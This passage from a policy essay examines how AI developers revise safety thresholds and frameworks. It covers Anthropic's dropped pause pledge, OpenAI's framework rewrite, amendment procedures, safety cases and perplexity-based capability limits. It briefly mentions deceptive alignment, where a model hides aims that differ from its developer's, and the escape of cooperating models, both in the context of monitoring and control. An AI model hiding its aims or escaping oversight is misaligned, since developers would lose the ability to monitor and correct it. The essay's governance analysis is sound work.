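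The argument for revision is a better justification for dropping the higher levels than for dropping the pause. Anthropic had deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, so it gave up few actual requirements, though it did give up the expectation that it would write them before it needed them. It dropped the commitment to pause because it concluded that keeping the promise would be expensive and, if rivals carried on, possibly harmful, not because it had found the danger to be smaller than it had thought. That conclusion may be right, but it is a judgement about competition, on which a company has a large financial interest and no special scientific authority.

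Later events complicate both sides. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026. According to a TechCrunch report relayed in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Anthropic decided to delay the pretraining of new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any security incident. Companies evidently sometimes slow down without a standing pledge. But a company that pauses voluntarily also decides when to resume, and nobody can hold it to conditions it never published.

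### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would rework its *Preparedness Framework*. By then, according to the disputed Financial Times report, it had disbanded the Preparedness team, which ran the framework. In the reply that Constantin reports, OpenAI says that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. By both accounts, OpenAI divides the work by subject among senior staff. This could improve each subject's definitions, since specialists would write them. Someone also needs to notice dangers that cross subjects, such as the escape of several cooperating models. Constantin argued in the original article that no single team now has a complete view.

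OpenAI wrote that it would "evolve" the framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment, and that it intended to "involve external organizations" as its approach developed. The Next Web reported that outside organisations would help revise the framework itself, which is a stronger commitment than OpenAI's wording supports.

OpenAI has since published a good deal, though apparently no replacement framework by the end of November:

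- On 1 September, it applied the existing Critical threshold to Astra.
- On 29 September, it published guidelines for reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they do not cover internal or external deployment, and quotes OpenAI as saying that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices".
- In October, in OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, it urged governments to set rules at once and to keep "strengthening rules as capabilities evolve".
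- On 18 November, it described its safeguards for research, internal use and public release, with a safety review between stages.

OpenAI was right to keep the old framework in force during the rewrite, because suspending it would have left Astra with no Critical threshold to meet. But many of the company's strictest rules, including its monitoring requirements, now appear in posts separate from the framework. OpenAI introduced these rules quickly after the breach, which is an advantage of letting a developer act alone. It could presumably relax them just as quickly, and readers who compare successive versions of the framework would not see the change.

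### Who proposes and who approves

The procedures for changing a definition differ most in whether anyone outside the organisation can stop a change.

| Definition | Who proposes a change | Who approves it | What the public sees | Outsiders' power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | New version and changelog | None |
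| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Safety Advisory Group, which oversees the framework | OpenAI's leadership, under a board committee's oversight | New version and change log | None |
| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | Legal department oversees updates | Board committee and Irish subsidiary's board, for important changes | New version, with reasons for material changes | None over the wording |
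| EU compute threshold | European Commission | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Published legal act | Parliament or Council can block it |
| California's definition of a frontier model | Department of Technology recommends | Legislature | Recommendations and bill | Companies and researchers advise, legislators vote |

OpenAI describes the roles of the advisory group, leadership and board committee in decisions about safeguards, and amendments to the framework seem to follow the same process. The process is weaker for amendments because the advisory group can cite the framework when it recommends a safeguard, but has no higher document to cite when leaders want to change the framework itself.

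Anthropic's Trust is the closest thing to an outside check at either company, but the board only has to consult it about a change and doesn't need its approval. Anthropic also has a third party review each year whether it has followed its main procedural commitments, and it lets staff report possible violations anonymously. The review and the reporting do little about a bad amendment, because a company that properly adopts a weaker rule and then follows it hasn't committed a violation.

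Public procedures for changing a definition are slow. California's legislature might take a year to correct an obvious error, and companies would lobby it throughout. A good procedure would quickly tighten a definition that turns out to be too loose, but take longer to consider a company's request to loosen one.

### Dates, triggers and one-way changes

One way to slow down only the suspicious changes is to date each definition. A company would state when a wording takes effect, which models it covers and when the next review is due. A looser wording would apply only to models whose training began after the company published it. In May 2025, this rule would have held Opus 4 to the older security standard while leaving Anthropic free to change the standard for its successors. A company could still loosen a rule before training a model it expected to be a problem, but it would have to do so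 before knowing exactly what the model could do.

The old definition also has to stay in force until a new one replaces it. If it expired first, a company could reduce its duties by missing its own deadline for revising the definition.

A fixed review date can come too late when systems improve fast. An ability that doubles every four months grows eightfold between annual reviews. Companies could also agree to review definitions after a serious incident or a large jump in capability. In its August announcement, OpenAI cited both kinds of event, the Hugging Face breach and the early evidence about Astra. With an automatic trigger, OpenAI would not have had to decide whether these events were serious enough to justify a review. Scheduled reviews are still necessary because slow harms such as emotional dependence may produce neither an incident nor a jump in capability.

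A trigger requires a company to review a definition but doesn't determine the outcome. A company could even use a review after an incident to remove a rule that the incident had shown to be inconvenient. A one-way rule guards against this by letting a company tighten a definition alone but requiring outside approval to loosen it. This addresses the main argument for fixed definitions, because the company can no longer weaken a commitment alone when it becomes burdensome. It also keeps most of the speed that defenders of revision want, because urgent corrections usually tighten definitions.

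The hardest problem with a one-way rule is that many amendments widen a definition in some ways and narrow it in others. Anthropic's newer wording for novel biological weapons covers some models that the old wording did not and excludes some that it did. A company could call such a change a tightening or a clarification. The safest solution is to keep both wordings in force until an outsider approves removing the old one. Meanwhile, a model that met either wording would need the safeguards.

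A one-way rule may also make companies promise less. If Anthropic had known in 2023 that it would need permission to withdraw its pause commitment, it might never have made the commitment, and the classifiers it built to comply with its policy might have come later. The rule also requires an outsider to grant or refuse permission. A regulator would have the authority to do this but might lack the expertise. A company could instead choose an expert evaluator, but that evaluator could lose future work by refusing. A one-way rule would also need threshold definitions and bodies to assess developers. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI, A Markup*, the Institute for Security and Technology's critique of proposals that OpenAI published in June 2026, found that OpenAI had specified both much less fully than its plan for federal law to override state law.

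### Safety cases in place of lists

A different approach is to stop writing detailed lists of controls, so there is less to amend. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. A safety case sets out that explanation as a main claim, the smaller claims that support it, and the evidence for each.

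Suppose a developer wants to release a model that finds flaws in software. A fixed list of controls might require a filter, account monitoring and checks on customers' identities. In a safety case, the developer would instead argue that releasing the model will not lead to serious attacks on hospitals, because the filter stops requests for attack programs, monitoring catches people who get past it, and hospitals receive warnings in time to repair the flaws. If criminals find a reliable way around the monitoring, the developer still has every control on the list, but its safety case has failed, so people can see that the model needs further safeguards without having to amend a definition.

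Safety cases suit dangers that work in very different ways. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which draws on practice in other safety-critical industries, sketches a case covering both help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims that differ from its developer's. A filter may be good evidence that a model won't help with such weapons but almost irrelevant to whether it is deceptively aligned.

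A convincing document can still rest on weak foundations. If a case depends on ten independent claims and the developer is 95 per cent sure of each, the chance that all ten are true is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

The developer also chooses which claims to make, and may leave out the one that turns out to be false. Engineers can support a safety case for an aircraft with decades of failure records, but a new AI model may behave in ways its predecessors never did. In guidelines quoted by The Indian Express, OpenAI treats safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

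Replacing thresholds with safety cases would be a mistake while this is so. Despite its faults, a threshold lets an outsider ask whether a model has a certain ability. A safety case is judged on whether its whole argument is good enough, and the company can lower that standard without changing its written policy. Safety cases work better as a replacement for the list of controls. A fixed threshold can determine when a company must produce a case, as Google DeepMind's critical levels do, and the case can then determine which controls the model needs. Someone outside the company should have the power to reject the case.

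### OpenAI's proposal of 30 November 2026

OpenAI has since proposed that developers share both the thresholds and the conditions for passing them. *People must remain in control of the future*, by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, calls for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Altman and Brockman also propose that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They want the conditions for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, or how well people can monitor what a model is doing, because models have become harder to monitor as they have improved.

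As a yardstick they propose perplexity, together with other evaluations. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, a word or piece of a word. If the model gave probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N tokens that actually came next in a text, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N.

A lower score means better predictions. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives figures from an essay that Pachocki published on 22 November. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI saw transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics once scores fell below 0.8. Pachocki expects further new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a model that scores 0.99 typically gives the correct token a probability of about 37 per cent, and one that scores 0.69 gives it about 50 per cent.

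Pachocki argues that new abilities appear as the score falls, even by these seemingly small amounts, and that nobody knows beforehand what they will be. He says OpenAI may not be testing for the next ones. This unpredictability is the best argument for using perplexity as a threshold. A list of specific dangers leaves out any that nobody has named, but a limit on general ability would still cover them. Developers could also agree on the limit in advance, and it would be harder to reinterpret than "significantly help".

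Perplexity misses a great deal, however. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reproduces four weaknesses that Pachocki himself lists:

- Developers use different test data, so their scores are hard to compare.
- The score does not correspond to any task that people care about.
- It leaves out progress made after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without improving the score.
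- Nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some text is inherently unpredictable.

The omission of later training is the most serious of these. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. In that time, OpenAI's models learned to reason through long problems, and the company began treating them as High in biology. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have let all of this happen without a review. A developer close to such a limit would also have an incentive to focus on reasoning, which doesn't affect the score. A perplexity limit could therefore add a safeguard against unknown dangers, but it can't replace thresholds for known ones.

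The thresholds are hard to space because the lowest possible score is unknown. Suppose it is 0.60. A fall from 0.99 to 0.94 removes about 13 per cent of the avoidable error, while an equal fall from 0.70 to 0.65 removes half. If the thresholds were evenly spaced, the jump in ability between them would keep growing, and developers would find this out only as they approached the minimum.

Perplexity also can't measure how far AI exceeds people, since language models are already better than people at predicting the next token. OpenAI would need other evaluations for that and would have to decide which people to compare AI with. If "human capabilities" include what people can do with AI tools, every better tool would raise the limit on the next model, so the proposed boundary would also have a moving baseline.

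OpenAI calls the limits "evolving" and says they can change "as confidence in safety, security, and alignment techniques increases and as human capabilities grow". Both are reasons to raise a limit. The proposal mentions no circumstances in which developers would lower one, such as discovering that an approved monitoring method doesn't work.

Pachocki's proposal also leaves open who decides. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that his essay did not specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Eight days later, Altman and Brockman narrowed the subject to monitorability but set no figure. InfoCom adds that they did not settle how to enforce the limits or what governments would do, and that outsiders cannot check OpenAI's scores, which come from its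 internal code.

OpenAI gave up something by publishing those scores, because they show competitors its progress. It also has a sound reason to want common rules, because it paused in September without knowing whether its rivals applied similar standards. If every leading developer accepted the same limit, none could use the excuse that stopping alone achieves nothing, which was Anthropic's main reason for dropping its pause commitment.

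Companies that share a limit would need an agreed procedure for changing it. thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a safety standards body by early 2027, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. If this body controlled the limits, no single company could loosen them when one of its models came too close to one. The three founders could still loosen them together, and they might all want to at the same time, so the body would need voting members who do not build AI models.
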